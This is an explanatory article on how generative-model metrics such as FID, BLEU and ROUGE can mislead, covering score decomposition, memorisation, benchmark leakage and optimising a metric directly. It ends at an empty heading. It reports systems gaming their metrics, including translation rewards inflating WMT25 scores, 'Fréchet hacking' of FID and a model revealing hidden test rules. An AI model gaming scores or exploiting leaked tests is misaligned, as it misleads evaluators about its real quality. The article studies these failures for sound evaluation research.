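A diffusion model can remove noise in a few large steps or many small ones. More steps take longer but reduce the numerical error in each image. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from the captions in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, more steps raise the average ImageReward but make FID worse. ImageReward is a learned metric trained on human preferences, and according to *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), it agrees with human rankings better than FID does.

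Lee and Kim explained this contradiction by splitting FID, the average squared distance that points have to move, into parts. If a point moves 3 units in one direction and 4 in a perpendicular one, its squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25. FID can be divided in the same way. For a direction *w* of length 1,

$$\text{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(w\cdot(x-T(x))\big)^2\Big]\qquad\qquad\text{FID}=\sum_{k}\text{FD}(w_k)$$

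where *x* is a point in the real Gaussian, *T*(*x*) is the place it moves to, and the sum runs over 2,048 perpendicular directions. Lee and Kim chose the directions so that the first accounts for as much of FID as possible, the second for as much as possible of the rest, and so on.

They began with 30,000 images, each made in 50 steps from a different COCO caption. The set had an FID of 14.6. The first direction accounted for 24.0% of this score, the second for 3.8% and the third for 2.5%.

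To interpret the directions, Lee and Kim wrote opposing descriptions for 24 concepts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They used CLIP to rank the COCO images by how well they fitted each description. The difference in average Inception features between the top and bottom 10% gave a direction for the concept. They then looked for a small combination of concepts that approximated each of the main directions. The combination for the first direction was mainly simplicity of composition, and its cosine similarity with that direction was 0.74. The generated images were on average 0.69 standard deviations closer to the simple end of this direction than the COCO photographs were. The second direction was a looser mixture of brightness, weather and setting, and the generated images varied less along it than the real ones did.

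They repeated the comparison with eight settings from 15 to 50 steps, keeping the directions fixed. The first direction accounted for 66% of the rise in FID as the number of steps grew, and the second and third for 3% and 2%. The average shift towards simple compositions grew from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations. FID therefore rose mainly because the images became less like COCO's cluttered scenes, which doesn't mean they looked worse.

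The label "simplicity of composition" is approximate. The 66% is for a direction almost identical to the line between the averages of the two sets, and simplicity is the best available description of that direction. The direction for simplicity itself, which Lee and Kim constructed without using FID, accounted for 39% of the rise. Repeating the 50-step analysis with DINOv2 features again linked the main direction to simplicity, though less closely. ImageReward is also a proxy, and part of its rise may come from the same shift if people tend to prefer simple pictures.

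The result also depends on which real images are used. Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with six collections, generating images from each collection's own captions. More steps worsened FID for COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, improved it for two collections of faces, and hardly changed it for MJHQ-30K, a collection chosen for its aesthetic quality. Each time, the average features of the generated images moved in a similar direction, which took them further from the everyday scenes but closer to the faces.

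These results matter because researchers often accept a faster way to generate images if it doesn't raise FID. Suppose a company cuts the number of steps from 50 to 15. Its FID on COCO would improve, and the company might conclude that quality had not dropped, but the same change would make FID worse on a collection of faces. Neither result shows directly whether individual images have improved. To find out, the company would need to look at the images or ask people to compare pairs made from the same prompts.

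Splitting a score by direction can also correct an explanation of it. In Lee and Kim's sample of generated proteins, a direction linked to overly regular structure accounted for 66% of the Fréchet distance. Researchers had partly attributed the high distance of generated proteins to a lack of beta sheets, a common folded structure. Although 58% of the sample had no beta sheet, the direction that separates proteins with beta sheets from proteins made of helices accounted for only 5.5% of the distance.

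### Precision and recall for generators

If one generator has a better FID than another, its images may be more realistic, more varied or both, and the score does not show which. *CADMA* (2026) points out that CMMD has the same limitation. To measure realism and variety separately, Sajjadi and colleagues (2018) proposed two scores based on the precision and recall used for classifiers. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator covers.

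The common version, from 2019, decides what counts as a resemblance by drawing a ball around each image in feature space. The ball's radius is the distance to the image's *k*-th nearest neighbour in its own set. If *G* is the generated set, *R* the real set and *d*ₖ the radius, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\big|\{g\in G:\ \lVert g-r\rVert\le d_k(r)\ \text{for some } r\in R\}\big|}{|G|}$$

Recall swaps the roles of the two sets. Suppose each image has one feature, *k* is 1, and the real images lie at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. A generator produces images at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. All three fall within the balls around real images, so precision is 1. The balls around the generated images cover the real images at 0, 1 and 2, so recall is 1/2. The two scores correctly reflect that the generated images are realistic but lack half the variety.

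Suppose the generator also produces a bad image at 6. Precision falls to 3/4, as it should. But the new image is 4.5 from its nearest neighbour, so its ball is large enough to cover the real image at 10. Recall rises to 2/3, although the generator still produces nothing like that image. A later measure called coverage avoids this by drawing balls only around the real images and taking the fraction that contain a generated one. Coverage is 1/2 here with or without the bad image.

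These scores can help explain a poor FID. For instance, *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) used recall to investigate why a competing method had done badly. But Stein and colleagues found that high precision did not consistently go with images that people judged realistic, even in feature spaces where the Fréchet distance agreed well with people's judgments. They concluded that precision measures other things besides realism, and recall other things besides variety, and they preferred to rank models by the Fréchet distance with good features.

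### FID as a distance between distributions

FID's defenders can reply that much of this criticism faults it for not doing something it was not designed to do. Heusel and colleagues wanted to measure how well generated data match observed data, not how good each image looks. A generator that produced the same beautiful portrait every time could score very well on ImageReward, but its FID would be terrible because its images would have no variety. On this view, the rise in FID in the COCO experiment was correct, because the generated images had become less like COCO.

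This is a good defence when the aim is to imitate a particular collection. A hospital that wants synthetic scans to train a classifier needs the right mix of common and rare cases, and a score for single images can't measure that. The defence doesn't justify using FID on COCO to choose a generator for advertising pictures, since customers don't want pictures as cluttered as COCO's. It also doesn't answer the findings about seat belts and diffusion models, where FID with Inception features was a poor measure even of how closely the generated images matched the real ones.

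Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful for following the progress of one training run, and say that very high values are a fairly reliable sign of failure. They add that when a simple change of settings improves FID, the images generally improve too, based on the experience of people who had together trained more than 10,000 models. The number of sampling steps now looks like an exception. They advise more caution when comparing different architectures or training methods, and recommend confirming any improvement with features from a network that was not trained on ImageNet.

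A low FID is weak evidence of generalisation. Researchers usually compute it by comparing generated images with the training set, so a generator that copied its training images would get a very low FID.

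## Why these scores cannot detect memorisation

Copying can also raise scores other than FID. For example, a translation system that has stored the test translations can get an excellent BLEU score. Better formulas would not solve this, because a metric's inputs do not include the information needed to recognise copying.

The argument starts from a metric's inputs. If *O* stands for a system's outputs and *R* for the target data, such as reference translations or real images, the score is

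$$s = M(O, R)$$

Generalisation is a relation between a system's performance and its training data. A correct translation is evidence of generalisation if the system had to work it out, but not if the translation was in the training data. Two systems with different training data can produce the same outputs on a test. The metric gives both the same score because its inputs are the same, so the score can't show which system generalised.

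Suppose a test consists of 100 multiplication problems with three-digit numbers. One program looks up each answer in a stored table of these 100 problems, and another calculates it. Both score 100%. For 347 × 268, which is not on the test, the first program has no answer and the second gives 92,996.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models that behave much like the table. The training data was web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. With about 100 copies, scores rose from near zero to near the maximum. The researchers then reworded the problems and kept the numbers, or changed the numbers and kept the wording. Either change reduced accuracy to almost zero, the level of models that had never trained on the test. These models had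 at most 344 million parameters and could not do competition maths, so nearly all of their score came from recall. A larger model may be able to solve some of the problems it has memorised, which makes recall harder to separate from problem-solving.

### What a held-out test set adds

Developers can reply that they don't interpret scores in isolation. They compute them on a held-out test set, where the table would score zero.

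A high test score is evidence against memorisation only if no test example entered the training data, and the score cannot confirm that. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a developer whose training data overlaps with a benchmark. The developer sees the training error fall and the benchmark score rise, just as they would if the model had improved. Detecting the overlap takes outside evidence, such as results on an unpublished version of the benchmark or on questions written after the training data was collected.

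A held-out score therefore supports a claim of generalisation only if no test data leaked into the training data, and only for cases like those the model was trained on. The pneumonia networks that recognised hospitals show why the score may not hold for other cases. Leakage is hard to rule out for language models, and deleting exact copies of test questions is not enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic examples can remain and still lead a model to the answer.

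### Leaked translations and BLEU

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, deliberately leaked test data into training to measure how much this raises BLEU. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They first searched the training text for their test examples and dropped the roughly 10% that were already there from the test. They then added test material from the 2023 WMT contest, covering ten language pairs, to the training text and compared the results with those of a model trained without it. They varied when the leak happened, whether it included the source text, the translation or both, and whether each example appeared 1, 10 or 100 times.

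When the training data contained test sources with their translations, in the format of the test, BLEU rose by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much. Even 9 points is several times the typical published improvement.

Some of this gain could have come from better translation, since professional translations are good training material. The researchers checked this on the 2024 WMT test sets, which had not leaked. The average gain on the leaked tests was up to 26 points larger than on the clean ones, so most of the largest gains came from recall of the leaked tests.

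Leaking only the source texts or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects. A leak at a single point in training immediately raised BLEU by up to 60 points, but much of this gain faded as training continued. Leaks spread evenly through training, which are closer to accidental leaks, had the largest lasting effect. For three languages the researchers had left out of the training data, including Wolof and Yoruba, BLEU stayed below 2 even with 100 leaked copies. The models apparently needed some knowledge of a language before they could memorise translations from it.

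The learned metric MetricX showed the same general pattern. It may measure translation quality better than BLEU, but it can still give a memorised professional translation a high score because the translation is good. The study's main limitation is that, with limited resources, the researchers used only one random initialisation and one ordering of the data for each model size. They also caution that the effect may not keep growing beyond 8 billion parameters.

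### Leaks in current models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaks in four public base models, language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test and their correct answers, none of which were in the prompt.

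Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, together with the reference solutions. It even copied a misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced item wrong:

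| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE fell from first place to last, so the original ranking is no longer good evidence that it generalises best. But the adjusted scores are not estimates of true ability, so they do not prove that ERNIE generalises worst. ERNIE could probably solve some of the problems it had memorised, so its adjusted score of 68.55 may be too low. The method also counts only word-for-word reproduction, so a model that had memorised paraphrases would keep its full score.

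The same study found weaker signs of leakage in models trained to act as agents. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. Harmony textbooks give similar ranges, so this is less conclusive than a copied misspelling. But according to an automatic judge, the model also stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

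### A generator that replays its training set

FID usually uses the training set as its target set. A generator that outputs every training image once then matches that set's mean and covariance exactly and scores 0. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues call this generator "copycat" in *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (2023).

Comparing the outputs with held-out images seems the obvious solution, but copycat still beat the best image generators in their tests on CIFAR-10. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, found the same when they compared a GAN with a replay of the CIFAR-10 training set. Lower is better in every row:

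| Measure | GAN | Replayed training set |
|---|---|---|
| FID against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| CNN divergence against training images | 12.8 | 0.0002 |
| CNN divergence against test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

(CNN divergence is the researchers' own metric, explained below.)

A held-out set can detect a lookup table that answers questions, because the table has no entry for a new question. An image generator with no prompt takes no input from the test set, so it can output its stored training images whatever that set contains. Those images are a random sample of real ones, and so are the outputs of a perfect generator. If the two sets are the same size, they have the same expected FID against held-out images, so FID can't distinguish copying from perfect generalisation.

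### Benchmarks that copying cannot win

Gulrajani and colleagues proposed that a useful generator should at least score better than its own training set:

$$D(p, q) < D(p, \hat p_{\text{train}})$$

Here *D* is the metric, *p* is the distribution of real images, *q* is the generator's distribution, and *p̂*_train is the distribution given by drawing training images at random.

A metric can give better scores to generators that meet this condition only if it needs a large sample of their images. Suppose a metric gives a reliable score from 1,000 images. A generator that stores a million good images and picks among them at random has a 61% chance of producing 1,000 without a repeat. Such a sample looks like one from a generator that never repeats, so the metric must give the two generators nearly the same score. In general, a metric that needs *m* images can't reliably detect a store of *m*²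 images. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, *m* is only about 224.

The researchers' CNN divergence uses a much larger sample of 25 million generated images. It trains a new network, called a critic, to distinguish these from held-out real images, and the score reflects how well the critic succeeds. If the generated images are repeats of 50,000 stored ones, the critic can learn to recognise each stored image, which gives the generator a bad score. This is why the GAN beat the replayed training set on this metric. In another experiment, the researchers found that a program would have to store 32 real images to beat a GAN on the Inception Score, 1,024 on FID and more than a million on CNN divergence.

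CNN divergence may give GANs an unfair advantage, because a GAN trains against a network much like the critic. Two other types of generator scored 16.2 and 18.1, worse than replaying the training set. Scores can also depend on software details, since every evaluation trains a network. Gulrajani and colleagues accept that memorisation is a valid solution for some uses, and their condition does not apply to those.

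### Tests for copying

A more direct test uses the training, held-out and generated images together. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, measure the distance from each held-out image and each generated image to its nearest training image. They take it as a sign of copying if the generated images tend to be closer.

Suppose three held-out images are at distances of 3, 4 and 6, and three generated ones are at 1, 2 and 5. The generated image is farther away in only 2 of the 9 possible pairs, when half would be expected without copying. With at least 20 images in each set, a standard rank test turns this count into a score:

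$$Z_U = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

Here *U* is the number of pairs in which the generated image is farther away, and *m* and *n* are the numbers of generated and held-out images. A strongly negative score suggests copying.

A generator may copy some kinds of image and draw others badly, and the two effects can cancel out. Meehan and colleagues therefore group similar images into clusters, run the test in each cluster and average the results. On simple two-dimensional data, they tested a generator adjustable from exact copying to heavy blurring. The Fréchet distance was almost the same for exact copying and for the best setting, while their score fell sharply as copying increased. But *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that the method can miss copying in regions that do not match the clusters.

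The test can also flag a generator that has copied nothing. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, simulated a generator that had no access to the training data but produced only typical cases near the centre of the distribution. Points near the centre are closer to all the real data, whether or not it was used for training. The generator scored −9.8, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of copying.

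One way to test for copying is to mix the training and held-out images, relabel them at random as training or held-out many times, and recalculate the result each time. A generator that copied its training images should be closer to the real training set than to most of the relabelled ones. For a simulated generator, 91% of the random relabellings gave a result at least as strong as the true labels did, so there was no evidence of copying.

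The test's accuracy also depends on the statistic it uses. Majhi and Bagchi tested 24 image generators that had copied almost nothing and 4 that had copied heavily. The original test detected all 4 but also flagged 10 of the 24. Counting near-duplicates, combined with relabelling, detected all 4 and flagged none of the 24. Relabelling is exact only if the held-out images were chosen at random from the same collection as the training images. Developers can arrange that before training, but outsiders who study a commercial model usually can't.

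Jiralerspong and colleagues wanted a single score that covers realism, variety and novelty. Their Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) works in these steps:

1. A network converts all the images into features.
2. The program places a bell curve around each generated image in feature space.
3. It adjusts the width of each curve to make the training images as probable as possible. If a generated image is a copy, its best width is close to zero, because a narrow spike gives the matching training image a very high probability.
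4. It calculates how probable the held-out images are under the average of all the curves. The narrow spikes contribute almost nothing here.

The score is

$$\text{FLD} = -\frac{100}{d}\log p(\text{held-out images}\mid\text{generated images}) - C$$

where *d* is the number of features and *C* is a constant that gives an ideal generator a score of 0. Lower is better.

To test FLD, the researchers gradually replaced good generated images with altered copies of training images. The gap between FLD on training images and FLD on held-out images revealed the copying for every alteration they tried, while the corresponding gap in FID was small and erratic. However, FLD gives novelty less weight than realism or variety, so a generator that mixes copies with new images can still score well. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the model with the best FLD also had the largest gap in the direction of overfitting.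 The gap is therefore worth reporting alongside FLD when copying is a concern.

### When diffusion models begin to copy

Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images, each for 100,000 steps, and counted near-duplicates among 500 generated images:

| Training images | Copies among 500 outputs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
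| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

Training time matters too. When they trained a model on 1,000 images for three times as long, it produced 24 copies.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues studied this with up to 32,768 photographs of faces. FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, so a model with 1,000 images would begin to copy after about 300,000 steps, and one with 10,000 images after about 3 million. The network first learns patterns common to faces in general, and only much later learns the fine detail of particular photographs. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) reports that Favero and colleagues independently found the same delay.

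Developers can avoid most copying by stopping training in time, but FID does not reliably show when to stop. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained models on CIFAR-10 and calculated FID against both the training and the test images. The two values stayed very close to each other, even as a model moved from generating new images to copying. This is because the training and test images are so similar as sets that any set of generated images must be about equally far from both. The model's error at removing noise from held-out images did reveal memorisation, because it began to rise while the error on training images kept falling. But developers prefer FID because this error is a poor measure of how good the images look.

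FID can even get worse when copying stops. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) varied the number of training images and found that, on three of the four datasets, at every model size, FID had a peak near the point where the outputs stopped being copies. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) treats FID as only a secondary measure because reproducing the comparison images can improve it.

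Some kinds of copying do worsen FID. In an experiment in *From Modes to Memories* (2026), some images appeared many times in the training data, and a third of the model's outputs were copies. Its FID was 26.46, compared with 3.90 for a control model and 4.70 when the copies were left out. This is probably because a few images made up a third of the output, which reduced its variety. A generator that copies all its training images equally often keeps their variety, so the copying does not worsen its FID.

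Models can also go through a stage between good generation and copying. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) describes models that, in this stage, produce too many images with common features, which the researchers call "slop". FID rose during this stage in a smaller model but may not reveal it in larger ones.

### Two networks with separate training data

The best evidence that diffusion models can generalise comes from changing the training data and checking whether the outputs change. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then had both networks generate an image from the same random noise.

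Two networks trained on up to 100 photographs each reproduced their own training images. With 1,000 each, they produced distorted versions of those images. With 100,000 each, they generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble the photographs in either training set. Copying can't explain this similarity, because the networks had no training photographs in common. The researchers consider the similarity much stronger evidence of generalisation than similar average performance on training and test images.

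Two networks of the same design could make the same mistakes, so the experiment does not show that they learned the true distribution of faces. Both training sets also came from one collection of celebrity photographs, so the result shows local generalisation in Chollet's sense.

A model that generalises in most of its outputs can still copy particular training images. Majhi and Bagchi examined 61 images that earlier researchers had identified as memorised by Stable Diffusion, using prompts known to trigger the copies. They confirmed 36 with a method that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. Even if all 36 appeared among 50,000 generated images, they would make up less than 0.1% of the set and hardly affect its FID. A company worried about privacy or copyright would have to search for such copies individually.

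## What happens when the score becomes the target

Developers can get a high score that is weak evidence of quality by optimising the metric itself, just as they can with a leaked test. Under Goodhart's law, the score becomes a worse guide to quality once it is the target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. Optimisation leaves the metric's formula unchanged but makes the outputs different from those on which researchers tested the metric.

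### How optimisation breaks a proxy

Ordinary summaries that share many words with the reference usually read well too, because they were written as normal prose, whether by a person or a machine. If a program alters summaries only to increase word overlap, nothing requires it to keep them readable.

Suppose a summariser can change in two ways. It can cover more of the article's main points, by an amount *x*, or insert more words that are likely to be in the reference, by an amount *y*. Both raise the score, but only the first helps the reader, and the inserted words do little harm at first and much more later:

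$$\text{score}=x+y\qquad\qquad\text{quality}=x-y^2$$

Both changes raise the score equally fast, so a training program that follows the steepest increase makes them in equal amounts:

| *x* and *y* | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 |

Quality peaks at 0.5 and then falls, while the score keeps rising at the same rate. Nothing in the score marks the turning point.

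Choosing among finished outputs, known as reranking, has a milder effect. Suppose a system produces 100 translations of each sentence and submits the one with the highest metric score. Each score is the translation's quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of 100 scores is then about 3.5 points above the average on average, but the chosen translation is only about 1.8 points better. In general,

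$$\frac{\text{expected gain in quality}}{\text{gain in score}}=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

where σ*_Q* and σ*_E* are the standard deviations of quality and error. A rival system that produces one translation per sentence, 2 points better than the first system's average, gains only 2 points in score. The metric ranks it lower although its translations are better.

This can happen without bad intentions. Some people deliberately make changes that they know will raise the score without improving the output. More often, developers train on a metric because they expect better outputs, and at first they may well get them. Over many years, a field's methods can also become fitted to a metric without anyone training on it. If hundreds of teams try new methods and publish the ones that improve FID, some of those methods will have succeeded because they suit FID's errors, just as some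 of the chosen translations above scored well by luck.

### Training on ROUGE and BLEU

Language models usually learn to predict the next word of a human text, but developers judge them by metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. In the 2010s, researchers tried to fix this mismatch by using the metric as the reward in reinforcement learning. Gehrmann recounts that they did this for translation, image captions and summaries, and that it led models to write text that scored well but was not fluent.

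Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a news summariser with ROUGE-L as its reward. Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE scores, but human raters found the summaries less readable than those of a model trained only to predict the next word. Combining the two objectives gave slightly lower ROUGE scores but the most readable summaries. The next-word objective penalises text that people would be unlikely to write, which ROUGE measures badly.

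Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, compared ROUGE with a reward model fitted to human preferences. They generated many summaries of each text and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score or the highest reward-model score. As they chose from more summaries, human preference for the ROUGE selections stopped improving sooner, and at a lower level, than for the reward model's selections. When they trained a summariser on the reward model for long enough, the reward-model score continued to rise while people liked the summaries less.

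These systems were much weaker than current ones. Later metrics compared meaning instead of word overlap, which greatly reduced the problem of disfluent text, according to Gehrmann. It also became common to validate a new metric and then train on it.

### The 2025 translation contest

The WMT contest of 2025 was a large test of that practice. For most language pairs, its automatic ranking averaged the scores of three learned metrics (MetricX-24, xCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL) and two model judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A). Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in that ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also rated.

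The human ratings were quite different, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and was in the top group for 14 pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was statistically level with the first-placed entry for only two pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean. These are the human scores, out of 100, for some of the translations from English:

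| Into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 2–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 11–16 |

(A range means that the ratings did not clearly separate neighbouring entries.)

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training explains the mismatch. Its developers had used reinforcement learning with two rewards. One was xCOMET-XXL, a larger version of a metric used in the ranking. The other was a judge that used the same prompting method as the ranking's two judges but ran on DeepSeek V3. Neither reward model was identical to one used in the ranking, so it seems that related metrics can share enough errors for the inflation to carry over. Several other systems also ranked lower in human evaluation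 than on the metrics, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or reranking.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody compared the system with a version trained without those rewards. It also can't account for the Maasai result, where the organisers used only chrF++, a variant of chrF, and Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first. People rated it well below the best system, although all the translations were nearly unusable.

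The organisers had averaged several scores to limit this kind of bias. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that this might not be enough, because the learned metrics tend to agree with one another and some teams had trained on the judges' method. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between metrics, so errors that most of them share remain. For Czech and Egyptian Arabic, for example, both judges ranked Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT, but all three learned metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT higher, and so did the average.

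One such error probably explains the extreme result for Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues found that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Metrics that compare a translation only with the source text usually receive no label for the target language, so they are likely to miss this error, and training on them does not discourage it.

Even so, Shy-hunyuan-MT was a good system for its size. It won for 10 language pairs among systems with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters. The rewards may have improved its translations but raised its scores by more than the improvement justified, as in the reranking example.

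Inflated scores can also harm other teams. The organisers could afford human ratings for only about 18 systems per language pair, and they chose those systems by automatic ranking. A good system that had not been optimised for these metrics could therefore lose its place to a worse one that had, and the good system's low automatic rank would become its official result. In March 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would judge every system in the next contest. The resulting human evaluation covers 48 systems, according to Kanojia and colleagues.

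Reranking remains popular because it works with any system and needs no further training. In 2025, eleven teams used a method that picks the candidate most similar to the others, as measured by a metric. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task (2026)* describes an alternative that compares candidates in pairs and picks the one with the most wins. The team found that this agreed much better with human judgements than standard reranking did.

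### Images that score better than real ones

FID had a similar problem for years before anyone trained on it at scale. Real ImageNet photographs held out from training have an FID of 1.68 against the training images, and by early 2026 several generators had scored below 1.5. Their outputs matched the training set's mean and covariance more closely than the held-out photographs did, but were not more realistic than photographs.

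Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, describe the field as having performed "gradient descent" on FID for nearly a decade. In April 2026 they used actual gradient descent to train generators to minimise FID.

The main obstacle was the number of images. A reliable FID needs about 50,000, but a training program can usually adjust a generator on only about 1,000 at a time. When Yang and colleagues calculated FID from each batch of 1,024 images alone, training made the generator worse, raising its FID from 3.31 to 3.84. They solved this by keeping running averages:

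$$\mu_t=\beta\,\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}\qquad M_t=\beta\,M_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}}\qquad \Sigma_t=M_t-\mu_t\mu_t^{\top}$$

Here μ is the mean of the features, *M* is the average of their pairwise products, and Σ is the covariance. With β = 0.999, the averages reflect roughly the last thousand batches. The program calculates FID from these averages but adjusts the generator only through the images in the current batch. This method, called FD-loss, reduced the same generator's FID to 0.81. Larger generators reached 0.72, less than half the score of real images.

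The method also works with networks other than Inception. To compare the results, Yang and colleagues calculated the Fréchet distance with six networks and divided each distance by the one for held-out real images:

$$\text{FDr}^6=\frac16\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\text{FD}_i(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\text{FD}_i(\text{held-out},\ \text{training})}$$

Real images score 1 by definition. These are the results for one of the smaller generators after training with different networks:

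| Networks used in training | FID | Six-network ratio | Ratio for CLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |

The version trained on Inception had the lowest FID, but Yang and colleagues found that it did not produce the best images. Objects had better structure in the versions trained on newer networks. A team that relied on FID would have rejected the SigLIP2 version as worse than the original generator.

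The six-network ratio favours generators trained on some of those six networks. The last column supports the same conclusion and is a fairer check, because none of these versions trained on CLIP. It isn't entirely independent, though, since SigLIP2 and CLIP both learned by matching images with text.

Two generators can have the same FID after their six-network ratios have moved in opposite directions. After training on Inception, the largest versions of pMF and JiT both had an FID of 0.72, but pMF's ratio had improved from 6.87 to 4.86, while JiT's had worsened from 7.66 to 10.18.

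Yang and colleagues also asked 17 people to compare grids of nine images, and collected 2,929 votes. For all three designs tested, people preferred generators trained with FD-loss on three networks to the original versions. But they still preferred real photographs to the best of these generators, which had an FID of 0.77. The study did not include the versions with an FID of 0.72. Those had worse six-network ratios than the versions people voted on, so there is little reason to expect they would have beaten the photographs.

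### Noise that lowers FID

In a stress test, Yang and colleagues optimised scores based on Inception with a learning rate 100 times the usual one, which changes the generator much faster. The resulting images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and the six-network ratio worsened from 13.70 to 50.66. Yet the two standard metrics alone would have suggested that the generator had improved. The Inception Score, for which higher is better, reached 660, compared with 232 for real images, and FID was 2.09, still better than the original generator's 3.31.

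In *AdvFD* (August 2026), Gao, Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect more simply by leaving the generator unchanged and searching for one noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The noise was clearly visible, but it reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56. Since the generator was the same, the whole improvement came from exploiting the metric.

The same thing can happen in ordinary training. Gao and colleagues trained a small JiT generator with FD-loss on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the distance between its images and the training images fell by 29.4% when measured with Inception features but rose by 8.5% with CLIP features. They call this "Fréchet hacking" and attribute it to the fixed network. Some faults barely change the Inception features, so training does little to correct them.

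Their remedy is to add a second network that changes during training:

$$\min_{G}\ \max_{\psi}\ \Big[\text{FD}_{\text{fixed}}(G)+\lambda\,\text{FD}_{\psi}(G)\Big]$$

*G* is the generator, ψ is the new network, and λ sets how much weight the new network gets. The program alternates between adjusting ψ to make the distance between real and generated images as large as possible, which brings out differences that the fixed networks miss, and adjusting the generator to reduce both distances. This is similar to how a GAN works, except that it compares whole sets of images.

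Without a further constraint, the new network could quadruple the Fréchet distance just by doubling all its features, which adds no information about the images. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that, across real images, they are uncorrelated and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

For two larger JiT generators, the method reduced the six-network ratio by about a third compared with FD-loss alone, and the images had fewer visible artefacts. The improvement extended to networks not used in training, so it is better evidence than another low FID would be. But the ratio is still a proxy, and Yang and colleagues, who devised it, warn that it could also be gamed.

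### Evidence that training on a crude metric can work

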